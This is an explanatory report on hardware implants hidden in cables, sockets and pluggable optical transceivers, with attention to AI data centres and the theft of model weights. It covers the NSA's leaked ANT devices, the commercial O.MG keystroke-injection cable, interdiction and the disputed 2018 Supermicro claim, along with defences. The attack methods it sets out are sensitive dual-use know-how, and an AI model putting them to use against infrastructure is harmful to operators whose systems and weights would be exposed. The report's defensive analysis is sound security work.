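# Implants hidden in cables, connectors and pluggable optical transceivers

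## What cables, connectors and transceivers contain, and why board inspection misses them

An implant is hardware or firmware that someone secretly adds to equipment to spy on, control or disrupt it. Firmware is the program stored inside a device, which runs without the owner installing anything. A search for implants in a server usually begins with the circuit boards, where the processors and memory sit. But the cables, sockets and optical units that join one board to another often contain chips too, and quite a few contain a complete small computer. A large AI data centre has tens of thousands of these parts, which carry the traffic between its machines.

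### From a GPU server to the switch

A GPU server is a computer with several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. One server is too small to train a large model, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them through switches, machines that receive data on one port and forward it through another. Data leaves the server through a network adapter, a card with a socket on its outer edge. On fast links the socket is a cage, a metal frame with electrical contacts at the back. A plug slides into the cage until it latches. Switches have rows of similar cages on their front panels. A plug's host is the device it plugs into, whether a switch, an adapter or a server.

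Plugs come in standard sizes. SFP carries one channel, QSFP four and OSFP eight, according to NVIDIA's guide to cable technologies. OSFP has become the preferred size for AI networks, according to the guide, partly because it has more space for components and can shed more heat.

The cable behind the plug is either copper or glass fibre, depending mostly on distance. The guide puts the limit for copper at under 5 metres, enough to cross a rack or reach the next one. Cheaper multimode fibre reaches 50 to 100 metres, and single-mode fibre can run for kilometres. With fibre, a pluggable transceiver, or module, converts the host's electrical signals into light and back again. It is a metal unit about the size of a finger, with electrical contacts at one end for the host and optical sockets at the other for a separate fibre cable.

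Slower links, such as those administrators use to manage servers, mostly run over ordinary network cable with the RJ45 plug used in homes and offices. Some other cables don't carry network traffic. Electronic Design describes cables from the chip company Astera Labs that link processors, GPUs and memory over PCIe and CXL, the connections normally found inside a server. These cables have a signal-processing chip in the connector.

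### What each part normally contains

A passive copper cable is the simplest of the high-speed parts. NVIDIA's *MCP7Y50-Nxxx 800Gb/s Twin-port 2x400G OSFP to 4x200G OSFP Passive DAC Splitter* (2023) describes one with no electronics in the data path, but each plug contains an EEPROM, a memory chip that keeps its contents without power. The host reads the EEPROM over two slow wires, separate from the data. The 256-byte record identifies the cable as copper and gives its length, vendor name, part number, serial number, date code and signal loss at four frequencies. Each OSFP end draws at most 0.1 watts.

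Copper weakens high frequencies, so faster or longer links need a chip to compensate. The simplest option is an amplifier, usually called a redriver. NVIDIA's *MCA7J60-Nxxx 800Gb/s Twin-port OSFP to 2x400Gb/s OSFP ACC Splitter Product Specifications* describes a passive cable with an added equalizer chip, which extends the reach to 4 or 5 metres, and again an EEPROM in each end. The more complex option is a retimer. Microchip's *Active Electrical Cable Technology* explains that a redriver boosts the part of the signal that copper has weakened, while a retimer sends the data out again on a clean clock. A retimer therefore has to recover the bits before resending them, whereas an amplifier boosts the waveform without decoding it.

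Cables with retimers, called active electrical cables, have many components in their plugs. A Microchip reference design for an 800-gigabit cable puts a retimer, a microcontroller, oscillators and two voltage regulators on the small circuit board inside the plug. A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip, with its own memory and program. *HiWire Active Electrical Cables*, from the manufacturer Credo, also lists error-correction circuits and gearboxes, which convert between different numbers and speeds of channels.

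Passive copper cables, which contain only wires and a tiny memory and were the easiest to vouch for, are disappearing from the fastest links. According to NVIDIA's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List*, issued in November 2025, the company's newest generation of InfiniBand, a network type common in AI clusters, has no passive copper cables because they would be too short at 200 gigabits per second per channel. Customers choose between cables with linear amplifiers, which draw 4.3 watts at the switch end, and cables with a DSP (a chip that cleans up and re-times the signal) in each end, which draw up to 27 watts. NVIDIA's *MCA4K00 1600Gbps to 1600Gbps OSFP Active Copper Cable Product Specifications* also mentions firmware in the cable itself, which detects which of three protocols the switch is using.

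An active optical cable consists of two transceivers with fibre permanently bonded between them. NVIDIA's *MFS1S00-HxxxE 200Gb/s QSFP56 MMF AOC Product Specifications* lists four optical transceivers per end, with retiming that can be switched on or off for each channel. A block diagram from the reseller AddOn Networks for a cable of the same speed shows driver chips that feed small lasers, photodiodes that convert incoming light into a weak current, and amplifiers that raise that current to a usable level. A microcontroller beside them is connected to the management wires.

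Separate transceivers use the same components. The 1.6-terabit module that NADDOD (2026) sells has one eight-channel retimer with a built-in output driver, a silicon photonics chip that imprints data on light from continuously shining lasers, eight photodiodes and two four-channel amplifiers. In March 2026 NVIDIA published a preliminary specification for a 1.6-terabit module for its Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. The module's microcontroller monitors supply voltage, temperature, laser current and light levels, and the switch software can read these measurements. The host can also send the module new firmware through the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), the standard that hosts use to identify, monitor and update modern modules. NVIDIA lists "secure firmware boot and update" among the features, so it evidently considers the firmware worth protecting.

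Older and slower optics are much simpler. In *Go Long!*, a talk about sending audio over network fibre, the network engineer Cartwright-Cox (2024) describes basic modules as having an EEPROM and only sometimes a tiny microcontroller to report temperature and laser level. Smart transceivers also contain a processor or an FPGA (a chip with logic that can be reconfigured after manufacture) able to handle network traffic. *FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) notes that such modules are already on the market, and that any SFP module has one interface facing the host and another facing the fibre. Traffic therefore has to pass through the module whatever it contains.

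Sockets normally contain the least. A cage is bent metal around a connector and may include plastic light guides for the status lamps. An RJ45 socket often contains small transformers that electrically isolate the board from the cable, coils that filter noise, resistors, capacitors and two indicator lights, but an ordinary one has no memory or processor.

Finding electronics is therefore suspicious in some parts and normal in others. A processor in a passive copper plug or an ordinary RJ45 socket would be very hard to explain innocently. Active electrical cables, active optical cables and modern transceivers contain a microcontroller by design, so an examiner has to establish whether it is the right microcontroller and whether it runs the right program. Both are much harder than finding the chip.

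### Added chips, substituted parts and altered firmware

An attacker can add a chip to an otherwise genuine plug or socket, leaving its original components in place. This is the compromise most people picture, and it leaves the most obvious physical trace because the altered part contains a component that others of the same model do not.

In a substitution, the attacker replaces the whole part with one that looks the same from outside and reports the same identity. The inside needn't look improvised, because the attacker may have designed the replacement as a complete product or started from a commercial smart transceiver. An examiner who doesn't know what the inside of a genuine part looks like would see a well-made module.

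Altering firmware changes only the stored program or data. Every chip is still the one the manufacturer installed, in the right place. How much the attacker gains depends on the part. An ordinary socket has nothing to reprogram. A passive copper cable has only its identification record, so changing it can directly do no more than give the host false information. In an active cable or transceiver, the microcontroller runs a program and may control the chips that carry the data.

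Rewriting the data stored in a module is common in the trade. Cartwright-Cox bought an optical module sold as a 1-gigabit part and found that it behaved exactly like a 10-gigabit one. A marking on it led him to a range of 10-gigabit modules from other vendors, and he concluded that somebody had "almost certainly" reprogrammed the EEPROM to say 1 gigabit. The evidence is circumstantial, and the likely motive was to sell stock that nobody wanted at its real speed. The host accepted the module without an error, and the vendor name and serial number in an EEPROM are likewise reliable only if whoever last wrote to it was honest.

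Adding a chip or swapping a part requires physical access at the factory, at a distributor, in the data centre, or through interdiction, which means intercepting equipment in transit and altering it before delivery. An attacker can change firmware in the same places, but one who already controls a switch may also be able to change the firmware in its modules remotely, through the update channel between host and module.

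### The limits of board inspection

Board inspection checks only whether a board carries the components it should and no others. Inspectors photograph both faces, X-ray the solder joints hidden under chips and take electrical measurements at chosen points. They compare the results with the design files or with a reference sample they believe is untampered. An extra or wrong component shows up as a difference. The method suits motherboards well because their components sit in fixed positions and boards of the same revision should share one layout.

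A cable or module is usually not on the board during inspection. It arrives separately, possibly from another supplier, and a technician plugs it in at the data centre. OIF's *CMIS*, a white paper by the industry body that maintains the standard, credits the popularity of pluggable parts to easy replacement in the field, interoperability and a competitive supply chain. These qualities also mean that every pluggable part in a switch can be replaced after the board has passed inspection. Technicians often handle these parts during routine maintenance. NVIDIA's module specification attributes 80% of transceiver link problems to dirty optical connectors, and a technician who goes to clean a connector may well end up swapping the module.

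The metal shell of a plug keeps in the radio noise that fast signals give off, but it also hides the contents from a camera. NVIDIA's guide calls copper and active optical cables "complete assemblies" that do not separate into plugs and wires, so an inspector often can't open a plug without ruining the cable.

An operator who opens or X-rays a module may have nothing reliable to compare it with. NVIDIA warns in the same module specification that manufacturing sites, labels, colours and dimensions may vary, and the serial number includes a code for the factory. Two modules with the same part number could therefore look different without either having been tampered with. Cartwright-Cox found it very hard to learn which chips are inside an optical module, and even harder to get their datasheets once he had the part numbers. Buyers who want a reliable reference will probably need the manufacturer's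 help.

Manufacturers solder the RJ45 socket to the board, so the inspector does see it, unlike cables and pluggable transceivers. The inspector can see that the socket has the right outline and is in the right place, but a metal shield hides the transformers and anything else inside. A check that treats the socket as a single item will therefore pass it even if it contains an implant.

This kind of inspection cannot detect altered firmware. Even perfect images of every chip in a module, matched against a perfect reference sample, do not reveal the program stored in its memory. Detecting the change requires reading or verifying the firmware itself.

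Co-packaged optics may return part of the problem to the board. This design, which NVIDIA's current range includes, builds the conversion to light into the switch next to its main chip, so the port no longer needs a pluggable transceiver. Lasers can remain replaceable, though, and OIF's white paper lists a pluggable external laser module among the parts that CMIS manages.

### What an attacker could want, and where it travels

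The most valuable thing in many AI clusters is the set of model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, which are enough to run it elsewhere. The storage network carries them in their most complete form. A server loads the weights from storage before it can run the model, and a training job regularly writes them back as a checkpoint, a saved copy from which it can resume after a failure. The links between GPUs also carry weights, but in slices, mixed with the intermediate results of training and spread over many cables. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, a DGX H100 server may use InfiniBand between GPUs and both InfiniBand and Ethernet for storage and other traffic, so the GPU and storage links can use quite different parts. Users' questions and the model's answers travel on other links, which connect the cluster to the outside world.

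An implant in a single cable or module can reach only the traffic on its own link, and high link speeds make that traffic harder to exploit. A link at 800 gigabits per second can move a terabyte in about ten seconds. The implant has to pick out the bytes the attacker wants, store them and get them out of the building, and each step is difficult for a small chip with little power. Encryption, where the operator uses it, makes it even harder to pick out the right bytes.

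An implant needs much less processing power to work on the management network. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a separate small computer that lets administrators restart the machine, reinstall its software or view its screen remotely, even when the main processor is off. It usually has its own RJ45 port, which runs at a gigabit per second or less and carries little traffic. A modest processor in a cable plug or socket could keep up with that. An attacker who can pose as an administrator on this network may be able to take over servers and copy the weights by ordinary means, so cheap copper cables may deserve as much suspicion as expensive optics.

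Disruption is the easiest aim, and practically every part in the cluster can be used for it. A module can drop its link now and then, or corrupt a few extra bits, without decoding any of the data passing through it. GPUs in a large training run regularly wait for one another to finish a step, so a single bad link can hold up many machines. The attack would also be hard to recognise, because cables and modules fail often enough on their own that an engineer who finds a link with too many errors will normally replace the part and carry on.

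## Cables with a computer in the plug

An ordinary USB cable contains wires and, in some USB-C versions, a small identification chip. Two well-documented USB cables also have a computer and a radio in the plug. One is COTTONMOUTH-I, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed in a secret catalogue in 2008. The other is the O.MG cable, which an American company sells openly to security testers. Both are designed mainly to attack the computer they plug into, rather than to intercept data on the wires.

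### COTTONMOUTH-I and the leaked catalogue

The NSA (2008) described the COTTONMOUTH-I cable on a page dated 5 August 2008 in its ANT catalogue, about fifty pages of spying equipment for Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit. According to the page, the cable's USB-A plug, the wide rectangular kind, hides a digital core, a USB hub, electronic switches and a radio transceiver. The hub could let the hidden computer share a port with whatever was at the other end of the cable. An operator could use the radio to load attack software onto the target computer, send it commands and collect data, even if the computer had no network connection.

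A separate sheet covers the digital core, TRINITY, which combines a microcontroller, an FPGA and two kinds of memory in one module. The NSA's price for TRINITY was $625,000 per hundred, or $6,250 each. The radio, HOWLERMONKEY, came on circuit boards shaped to fit each hiding place, and the smallest on its sheet measured 30.5 by 6 millimetres. One version of COTTONMOUTH-I was permanently attached to a USB keyboard, and another could have an unmodified connector at the far end. The catalogue's related implants COTTONMOUTH-II, COTTONMOUTH-III and FIREWALK sit in sockets instead of cables.

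Fifty COTTONMOUTH-I units cost $1,015K, or about $20,300 each. The surviving scans of the catalogue are poor, but *COTTONMOUTH-I*, a transcription by the security writer Schneier (2014), has the same figure. Some press coverage got the price wrong. For example, The Register's *How the NSA hacks PCs, phones, routers, hard disks* gave $200,000 for fifty cables, about a fifth of the real price.

The catalogue became public on 29 December 2013, when the German magazine Der Spiegel reported on it in *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013). The German version of the article included only a couple of the pages, according to *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013), but other websites soon carried the full set. The leaker remains unknown. According to Crypto Museum's *NSA*, the catalogue is believed to have come from somebody other than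 Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents that year, though many people assume he leaked it.

The catalogue is good evidence that the NSA had designed and priced such a cable, but much weaker evidence that anyone used one. The COTTONMOUTH-I page is mostly in the future tense and gives the availability date as January 2009, five months after the date on the page. In other entries, the NSA described JETPLOW, an implant for Cisco firewalls, as "widely deployed", and noted that GOPHERSET, an implant for phone SIM cards, was released but not deployed. The COTTONMOUTH-I entry has no comparable statement and names no target or method of delivery. Interdiction would have been one possible method, since Der Spiegel also reported that the NSA intercepted computer deliveries, according to the Associated Press (2013).

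Evidence of use is stronger for RAGEMASTER, a far simpler device in the same catalogue. It cost $30 and was hidden in a VGA cable, the older type that connects a computer to a monitor. It has no processor. It taps the wire that carries the red part of the picture, and when an operator points a radar at the cable, the reflection carries that signal back, so the operator can reconstruct the screen. The NSA listed RAGEMASTER as operational, and a 2009 sheet for a radar beacon lists finding "deployed RAGEMASTER units" as one of the beacon's typical uses. Some servers still have a VGA socket for a technician's monitor, but the device could show an attacker only what appears on that monitor, and most servers in a large cluster run without one.

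### The O.MG cable

A security tester known as MG made the O.MG cable. In *O.MG Cable*, he wrote that the prototype took about $4,000 and 300 hours of work over a month, during which he also had to learn to design circuit boards. He told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that COTTONMOUTH was among the devices that had impressed him in the leaked catalogue. His earliest cable used a circuit board of roughly 8 by 12 millimetres, about half the area of the smallest HOWLERMONKEY radio board. That cable had no radio, though, and could only type keystrokes he had programmed in advance. He added Wi-Fi later.

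Making the cables turned out to be harder than designing them. Those that MG sold at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2019 took him eight hours each, and half of them failed. When factories took over most of the work, more than half of the first batch had microscopic cracks in a power-supply component because workers had thrown finished boards together into a bag. A single skilled person could develop such a cable cheaply, but making it reliably in quantity took months and a good deal of money, which wouldn't be much of an obstacle for an intelligence agency.

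Hak5 sells the cable in two tiers. According to its *O.MG Tier Compare*, the Basic model has eight slots for stored attack scripts, each up to 4,000 keystrokes long, and can type 120 keys a second. The Elite model has between 50 and 300 slots, accepts scripts of up to 1.5 million keystrokes and types up to 890 keys a second. It can also record up to 650,000 keystrokes from a keyboard connected through it, exchange data with the target computer, and take commands over an encrypted internet connection. Other functions include erasing the cable's contents and triggering a script when the cable detects a particular wireless network.

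Buyers choose a USB-A or USB-C plug for the active end, which holds the electronics, and a Lightning, micro-USB or USB-C plug for the other. Hak5's *O.MG Cable* gives the standard length as one metre. Hak5's *O.MG Cable, Woven* offers a USB-C version with a fabric covering and unmarked plugs. MG's site, O.MG, also lists the implant in a USB adapter and in an imitation data blocker. A real data blocker is a small adapter that lets a phone charge from an unfamiliar port without exchanging data. The imitation also blocks data from the port, but then sends data of its own.

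Prices depend on the version and the seller. Mehnert, writing for the repair site iFixit, said the Basic version started at $120, while 9to5Mac reported that early buyers of the Elite paid $180 or more. Hak5 has advertised an Elite cable with its programmer and a cable detector for $214.97, reduced from $244.97. The European reseller Lab401 has sold the cable alone from €295. These prices are all around a hundredth of the COTTONMOUTH-I price, before adjusting for inflation.

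| | COTTONMOUTH-I | O.MG cable |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in a USB-A plug; MG remembers it as "big and chunky" | Fits in a USB-A or USB-C plug of ordinary size |
| Price | About $20,300 each, in a batch of 50 | Roughly $120 to €295 |
| Radio | Purpose-built short- to medium-range transceiver | Wi-Fi |
| USB traffic | USB 1.1 hub, up to 12 megabits per second | USB 2.0, up to 480 megabits per second |
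| Availability | US government users, planned for January 2009 | Public sale since 2019, in countries that Hak5 serves |

The drop in price puts these attacks within reach of more people, and public sale makes them harder to trace. MG argued that an investigator who found a COTTONMOUTH cable would have a good idea who made it, whereas an O.MG cable could belong to anyone. Crypto Museum notes that the NSA built most of its ANT devices from commercial parts so that nobody could trace them to the agency. Both may be right, since an unusual assembly of common parts can still reveal who made it, but an attacker who buys a finished commercial product avoids that risk.

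To limit misuse, Hak5 sells only to countries that export rules explicitly allow, according to MG, and ships the cables deactivated, so the buyer needs a separate programmer to activate them. MG also told Rhysider that one of his manufacturers had lost a box of about a hundred cables. He thought the factory had probably shipped them to a customer expecting normal ones. The deactivated cables would have been of little use to an attacker, but the mistake suggests how easily an altered cable could enter an ordinary supply chain, even without interdiction.

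### Power, data, keystrokes and radio

The O.MG implant runs on a little of the 5-volt power that a USB port supplies, so it needs no battery. It stops working when someone unplugs the cable or the port loses power. Many computers keep some USB ports powered while they are asleep or switched off, so the implant may keep running during those times.

While dormant, the implant does not interfere with the data wires. A phone or disk at the other end connects and charges normally, and data moves at USB 2.0 speed. Hak5 claims that the dormant cable produces no logs and no detections. This is plausible for the computer's own records, because software cannot see a component that has not signalled its presence. Laboratory equipment may still be able to find the implant. The speed limit is a possible clue, since a fast external disk that suddenly runs at USB 2.0 speed may be connected with the wrong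 cable.

When an attacker activates the implant, it connects to the computer as a new device. Every USB device sends its host a description that includes numbers for the manufacturer and product and a code for the type of device. The implant identifies itself as a keyboard. Operating systems already have software for keyboards and normally accept one without asking for approval, because a user with no working keyboard could not respond. The implant can then type commands, which the computer treats as if the logged-in user had typed them, so the attacker gets only that user's permissions. At a locked screen the implant has to enter a password, which an Elite cable may already have recorded if the keyboard is connected through it.

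The Elite model's two-way channel works over the same keyboard connection. MG described it to Rhysider as a network interface that looks like a keyboard to the computer. A machine with no network connection could use it to send data to the implant, which passes the data on by radio. The amount is likely to be modest, because a standard full-speed keyboard connection carries at most 64 bytes per millisecond in each direction. At that rate, a terabyte would take about six months.

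The operator controls the cable from a web browser, either by connecting to it over Wi-Fi from nearby or by having it reach a server on the internet through an existing Wi-Fi network. COTTONMOUTH-I could relay messages through other COTTONMOUTH devices, but the attacker needed compatible NSA radio equipment within range. Wi-Fi removes that requirement, but it also makes the implant easier to detect, because defenders can survey for Wi-Fi with common equipment, whereas few would recognize a HOWLERMONKEY signal.

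### Which parts of an AI cluster are exposed

The active end of an O.MG cable must be plugged into a USB host port, which is a port on the computer that controls the connection. The cable cannot attack a GPU network directly, because the QSFP and OSFP cages that link GPU servers to switches have different contacts, do not carry USB, and connect to nothing that would accept a keyboard. An 800-gigabit link is also more than a thousand times faster than USB 2.0. An implant in a network cable would therefore need different electronics and a different way of gaining control. It is still fair to worry about the larger plugs on network cables, since the O.MG cable shows that a useful computer and a radio fit inside a small one.

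The USB ports in a cluster are mostly for maintenance. Servers usually have a few for attaching a keyboard or installing software from a drive, and some have one connected to the baseboard management controller. Many switches have a USB port for loading software. Some also have a USB console port, where the switch is the device and the technician's laptop is the host. If the cable's active end is plugged into the laptop, the implant would threaten the laptop first, and the laptop may well be the better target.

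A GPU server in a rack is a fairly poor target for injected keystrokes. Nobody is normally logged in at its physical console, so the implant would type at a login prompt. It might have more success while the server restarts, if the administrators have not set a password on the firmware menus. Administrators' computers and shared maintenance consoles are more exposed, because people log in to them with powerful accounts and often plug in cables. An implant that gains control of such a session could copy model weights over the cluster's own network, so the slow radio link would need to carry only commands.

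MG told Rhysider about one test in a server room. He had heard about it from the testers, who worked for the US Department of Defense, and there is no independent account of it. The team replaced a cable on a server, apparently one used to charge a wireless mouse, with an O.MG cable that connected to the building's guest Wi-Fi. They also installed two network devices that were easier to spot. The defenders found those within a day and searched the room, but they missed the cable. The server had software to detect persistent malware, and its owners wiped the operating system about once a week. Neither measure ended the attack, because the cable could type the commands again after each wipe. The team kept its access for six months, until the contract ended.

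In another of his stories, testers attacked a forensic laboratory by submitting an external hard drive with the implant in its attached cable. The laboratory's staff connected the drive to their evidence computer and left it there for six days while they copied it. The computer was supposed to have no route to the internet, but the laboratory had blocked only connections by domain name, so the testers could connect using numerical addresses. A data centre that accepts diagnostic drives from suppliers, or sends failed disks for analysis, has a similar weakness, which checking loose cables would not address.

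### Defences for USB ports

Turning off the external USB ports protects GPU servers with little effect on daily work, because the baseboard management controller already gives administrators a remote screen and keyboard. Administrators can usually turn the ports off in the firmware settings, and they can also put locking covers over the sockets. The remote keyboard often appears to the server as an internal USB device, however, so a rule that bans every USB keyboard may also lock out the administrators. A port with its data connection off may still supply power, which would let a cable left in it run its radio but not type. The protection ends whenever a technician turns a port back on for a repair. Administrators' computers get only partial protection, because they need ports for their own keyboards.

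Where ports have to stay on, software can restrict them to an allow-list of approved devices. Lists based on manufacturer and product numbers are weak against this cable, because Hak5 advertises that the cable can imitate any such number. Rules about behaviour are harder to get around. The computer could refuse a second keyboard, reject any keyboard on a port intended for storage, or flag typing at 890 keys a second, which no person can manage, although an attacker can choose a slower speed. An allow-list usually takes effect only after the operating system has started, so it does not protect the firmware menus. It also does not stop the keystroke recorder, because the computer detects only the approved keyboard at the far end of the cable. Hardware security keys help against the recorder, because a recorded password is then not enough to log in.

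Operators can control the cables themselves by buying them from a known source, numbering them, locking up spares and discarding any that nobody can account for. This suits a data centre, which should have few USB cables in legitimate use. It relies more on records than on inspection. MG delayed one model because its plug was 0.3 millimetres longer than the original, and he recalled that a blind colleague could not tell an O.MG cable from a normal one by touch. CT scans can reveal the electronics, but few operators will scan every charging cable. Cables without data wires are a good choice where people only need to charge something, provided that the operator knows the wires are absent.

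MG also sells a Malicious Cable Detector. According to O.MG, the manufacturer, it detects "all known malicious cables" and doubles as a data blocker. It may be reliable for MG's own products, but a state agency's custom cable would not be among the known ones. The imitation data blocker on the same site shows that protective accessories need a trustworthy source as much as cables do.

The server-room test suggests that restricting Wi-Fi is another defence. A cable with a hidden implant has more trouble reaching the internet if guest Wi-Fi doesn't extend to the server hall or requires individual credentials. Approving wireless devices by hardware address is not enough, because the O.MG cable can also copy an approved address. An attacker near the building could still set up a separate Wi-Fi network for the cable to join, so operators also need to look for unfamiliar transmitters.

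The USB-C authentication standard lets a host ask a charger, device or cable for a digital certificate and check cryptographically that the part holds the matching secret key. The host can then refuse data or power to a part that fails. An implant can easily copy a product number but not a well-protected key. The standard does not cover USB-A, and it helps only if both the host and the cable support it and the owner enforces it. Few ordinary cables and computers appear to support it. It can also miss a genuine cable that somebody has altered. The certificate identifies only the chip that holds the key, so that chip could still give the correct answer after somebody has added another chip to the data wires.

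## Sockets and board connectors with hidden electronics

An attacker who wants an implant to stay with one machine can put it in a socket on the circuit board instead of in a cable. The socket is soldered to the board, so it is less likely than a cable to be borrowed or thrown away, and the implant stays in place when cables are replaced or the operating system is reinstalled. The NSA's leaked ANT catalogue of 2008 includes three such implants: FIREWALK, COTTONMOUTH-II and COTTONMOUTH-III. The best-known claim of finding one in a working server, made in October 2018, has not been confirmed.

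### What an ordinary socket already hides

Some network sockets are made with a chip inside. Crypto Museum's *FIREWALK* describes a common stacked type that combines a network socket and two USB sockets in one housing. Besides the usual lights and transformer, some versions contain the network chip that turns the signals on the cable into data. A chip in a socket therefore doesn't by itself prove that there is an implant, and the inspector has to know which version the board's manufacturer ordered.

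The metal shell of a shielded network socket helps conceal an implant inside it. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins demonstrated an implant on the main board of a Cisco firewall, using a 5-millimetre chip from a $2 hobby board. According to Boing Boing, he said a metal radio-shielding can would have made the chip even harder to detect. An implant in a network socket also has access to all the traffic on the port.

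Power is a bigger problem than space. The board has to power an Ethernet socket's indicator lights, but those need very little. A reader of the server review site ServeTheHome objected to the 2018 claim by saying, with slight exaggeration, that Ethernet sockets have no power supply unless they are combined with USB. A USB socket has a 5-volt supply meant for external devices, which may be why the NSA chose stacked sockets for both FIREWALK and COTTONMOUTH-III.

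### FIREWALK

The catalogue page transcribed in *FIREWALK* (Schneier, 2014) describes a network implant in a stacked RJ45 and USB socket. It worked on copper Ethernet at 10, 100 or 1,000 megabits per second. It could copy traffic, filter it and send the selected part out by radio. It could inject packets, the small units in which networks carry data, on command.

Together these functions gave the operator a tunnel into the network. A computer at the NSA's Remote Operations Center could exchange traffic with machines behind the target's firewall, much as if it were plugged in there. The radio bypassed the firewall and could also reach a network with no outside connection.

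FIREWALK used TRINITY, the same computer module as the COTTONMOUTH-I cable. Crypto Museum lists a 180 MHz processor, an FPGA with a million logic gates, 96 megabytes of working memory and 4 megabytes of program storage. A busy gigabit link carries up to 125 megabytes per second in each direction, enough to fill that memory in less than half a second. The implant therefore had to discard nearly everything as it arrived, and FPGAs are good at that kind of filtering. Its radio was also almost certainly much slower than the wire. FIREWALK would have suited an attacker looking for passwords or administrators' commands, but would have been a poor way to copy a terabyte of model weights.

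FIREWALK also used the same HOWLERMONKEY radio as COTTONMOUTH-I. A commenter on Schneier's post, signing as Nicholas Weaver, found it strange that FIREWALK transmitted at all and would have expected it to reflect a radar beam instead, as the RAGEMASTER monitor cable did. Defenders can listen for a device's transmissions.

The NSA listed a prototype as available in August 2008, at $537K for fifty, or about $10,740 each, roughly half the price of COTTONMOUTH-I. As with COTTONMOUTH-I, the entry records no deployment.

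### COTTONMOUTH-II and COTTONMOUTH-III

COTTONMOUTH-III occupied the same kind of stacked socket as FIREWALK but attacked the computer over USB. According to the NSA page in *COTTONMOUTH-III* (Schneier, 2014), the housing contained much the same parts as the COTTONMOUTH-I plug, doing much the same job, but with a faster USB 2.0 hub. The page describes no function for reading the housing's network socket. It gives a date of May 2009 and a price of $1,248K for fifty, or $24,960 each, more than twice FIREWALK's price.

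In COTTONMOUTH-II, the NSA put only the hub and its switches in the socket, a stacked pair of USB ports, and wired them to a computer and a long-range radio relay elsewhere in the machine's case. The relay could be larger than anything that fits in a socket, but somebody who opened the case might notice it. According to the page in *COTTONMOUTH-II* (Schneier, 2014), the design still needed further integration before anyone could deploy it.

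That page lists two prices for fifty units, $200K and $1,015K. The second matches the price of COTTONMOUTH-I and probably belongs to it, so COTTONMOUTH-II would cost $4,000 per unit. The mix-up may also explain why The Register gave the wrong price for COTTONMOUTH-I.

A socket implant is harder to install and remove than a cable implant. Anyone with a minute alone in a server room can swap a cable, but replacing a socket takes soldering equipment and practice, or a prepared replacement board. Careful handling of cables offers no protection once the socket is installed, because even a trusted cable has to plug into it. Turning off the USB ports in the firmware settings should stop COTTONMOUTH-III from exchanging data with the computer, but it would not affect FIREWALK, which works on the network wires.

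### How an altered socket could reach a board

An attacker could supply altered sockets to the factory that assembles the boards, which would avoid the need for later soldering. But this is a clumsy way to target one customer, because boards of the same model go to many buyers and each extra altered board is another chance of discovery. It also leaves a trail back to a particular supplier.

Repair and maintenance offer a more selective route. A board sent for repair may come back with a different socket, or a technician may replace the whole board. Other commenters on Schneier's posts thought interdiction would work similarly. One estimated that a practised team could replace a stacked socket in an hour or two, while another suggested swapping in ready-made boards kept for the few common models. These are outsiders' guesses, but they are consistent with the general point that a short shipping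 delay could give an attacker enough time.

The evidence that the NSA intercepted shipments comes from reporting on leaked documents, including the Der Spiegel report on computer deliveries and the journalist Glenn Greenwald's account of altered firmware in Cisco routers. *Interdiction in Practice* (Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues, 2019) cites Greenwald's account, but calls the interceptions alleged and notes that the technical details remain very unclear. The reports make interdiction a realistic threat, especially for a buyer whom an intelligence agency has singled out, but they do not connect any intercepted shipment with FIREWALK or the COTTONMOUTH sockets.

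Swierczynski and colleagues tested how much an attacker could do to a product in transit, using an encrypted Kingston USB drive with a US government security certification. After working out how the drive's FPGA performed the encryption, they altered its stored configuration so that the drive still seemed to encrypt normally, but anyone who knew 32 matching samples of plain and encrypted data could recover everything on it. The preparation was laborious, but they estimated that the attack would then take about a day. Because they changed stored data instead of adding a chip, the experiment supports the general feasibility of tampering in transit but is only indirect evidence about sockets.

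### The 2018 claim about a Supermicro server

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese intelligence had arranged for tiny chips to be added to motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian server maker, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. Five days later, Bloomberg published a separate allegation about a network socket. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New evidence of hacked Super Micro hardware found in U.S. telecom* (2018) contains that allegation in full.

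The source was Yossi Appleboum, a former member of Israeli army intelligence and co-chief executive of Sepio Systems, a hardware security company. He said a large US telecom company had hired Sepio to scan several data centres. Sepio's software detected unusual communications from a Supermicro server, and a visual inspection revealed an implant built into its Ethernet connector. The telecom company removed the server in August 2018. Bloomberg did not name the company because Appleboum had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

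According to Appleboum, the altered connector had metal sides where he would have expected plastic. He said the metal was needed to carry heat away from the small computer inside. Metal sides alone are weak evidence of tampering, because many ordinary network sockets have metal shells to keep in radio noise. One ServeTheHome reader made that objection, while another had checked racks of Supermicro servers and found no metal inside the network ports. Sockets evidently vary, so a metal one would be suspicious only if the same board model normally had plastic.

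The network evidence sounds stronger. Sepio found that the server appeared on the network as two devices in one, with the implant communicating separately while all the traffic seemed to come from the trusted server. Three experts who had analysed foreign implants for the US Department of Defense told Bloomberg that Sepio's detection method was sound, but Bloomberg did not report that any of them had examined the connector. The finding could also have an innocent explanation, because some servers let the baseboard management controller share a network port with the main machine. Sepio presumably considered this, but outsiders can't check without the network recordings.

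Where the tampering happened is also in doubt. Bloomberg reported that Appleboum had determined from his inspection that somebody modified the server at the factory, and that Western intelligence contacts had told him it came from a subcontractor in Guangzhou. But on the day the story appeared, his "educated guess" in ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro* was that most tampering happens after manufacture, because it is easier to do then and harder to trace. He recalled a case outside the United States in which somebody had taken money to switch boxes during shipment. He also said that he had found similar manipulation in equipment from several large American brands, including Ethernet switches, and that he thought Supermicro was innocent. His guess about tampering in general is compatible with a factory modification of this server,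 but ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* reports that he had told Bloomberg the tampering probably took place in transit.

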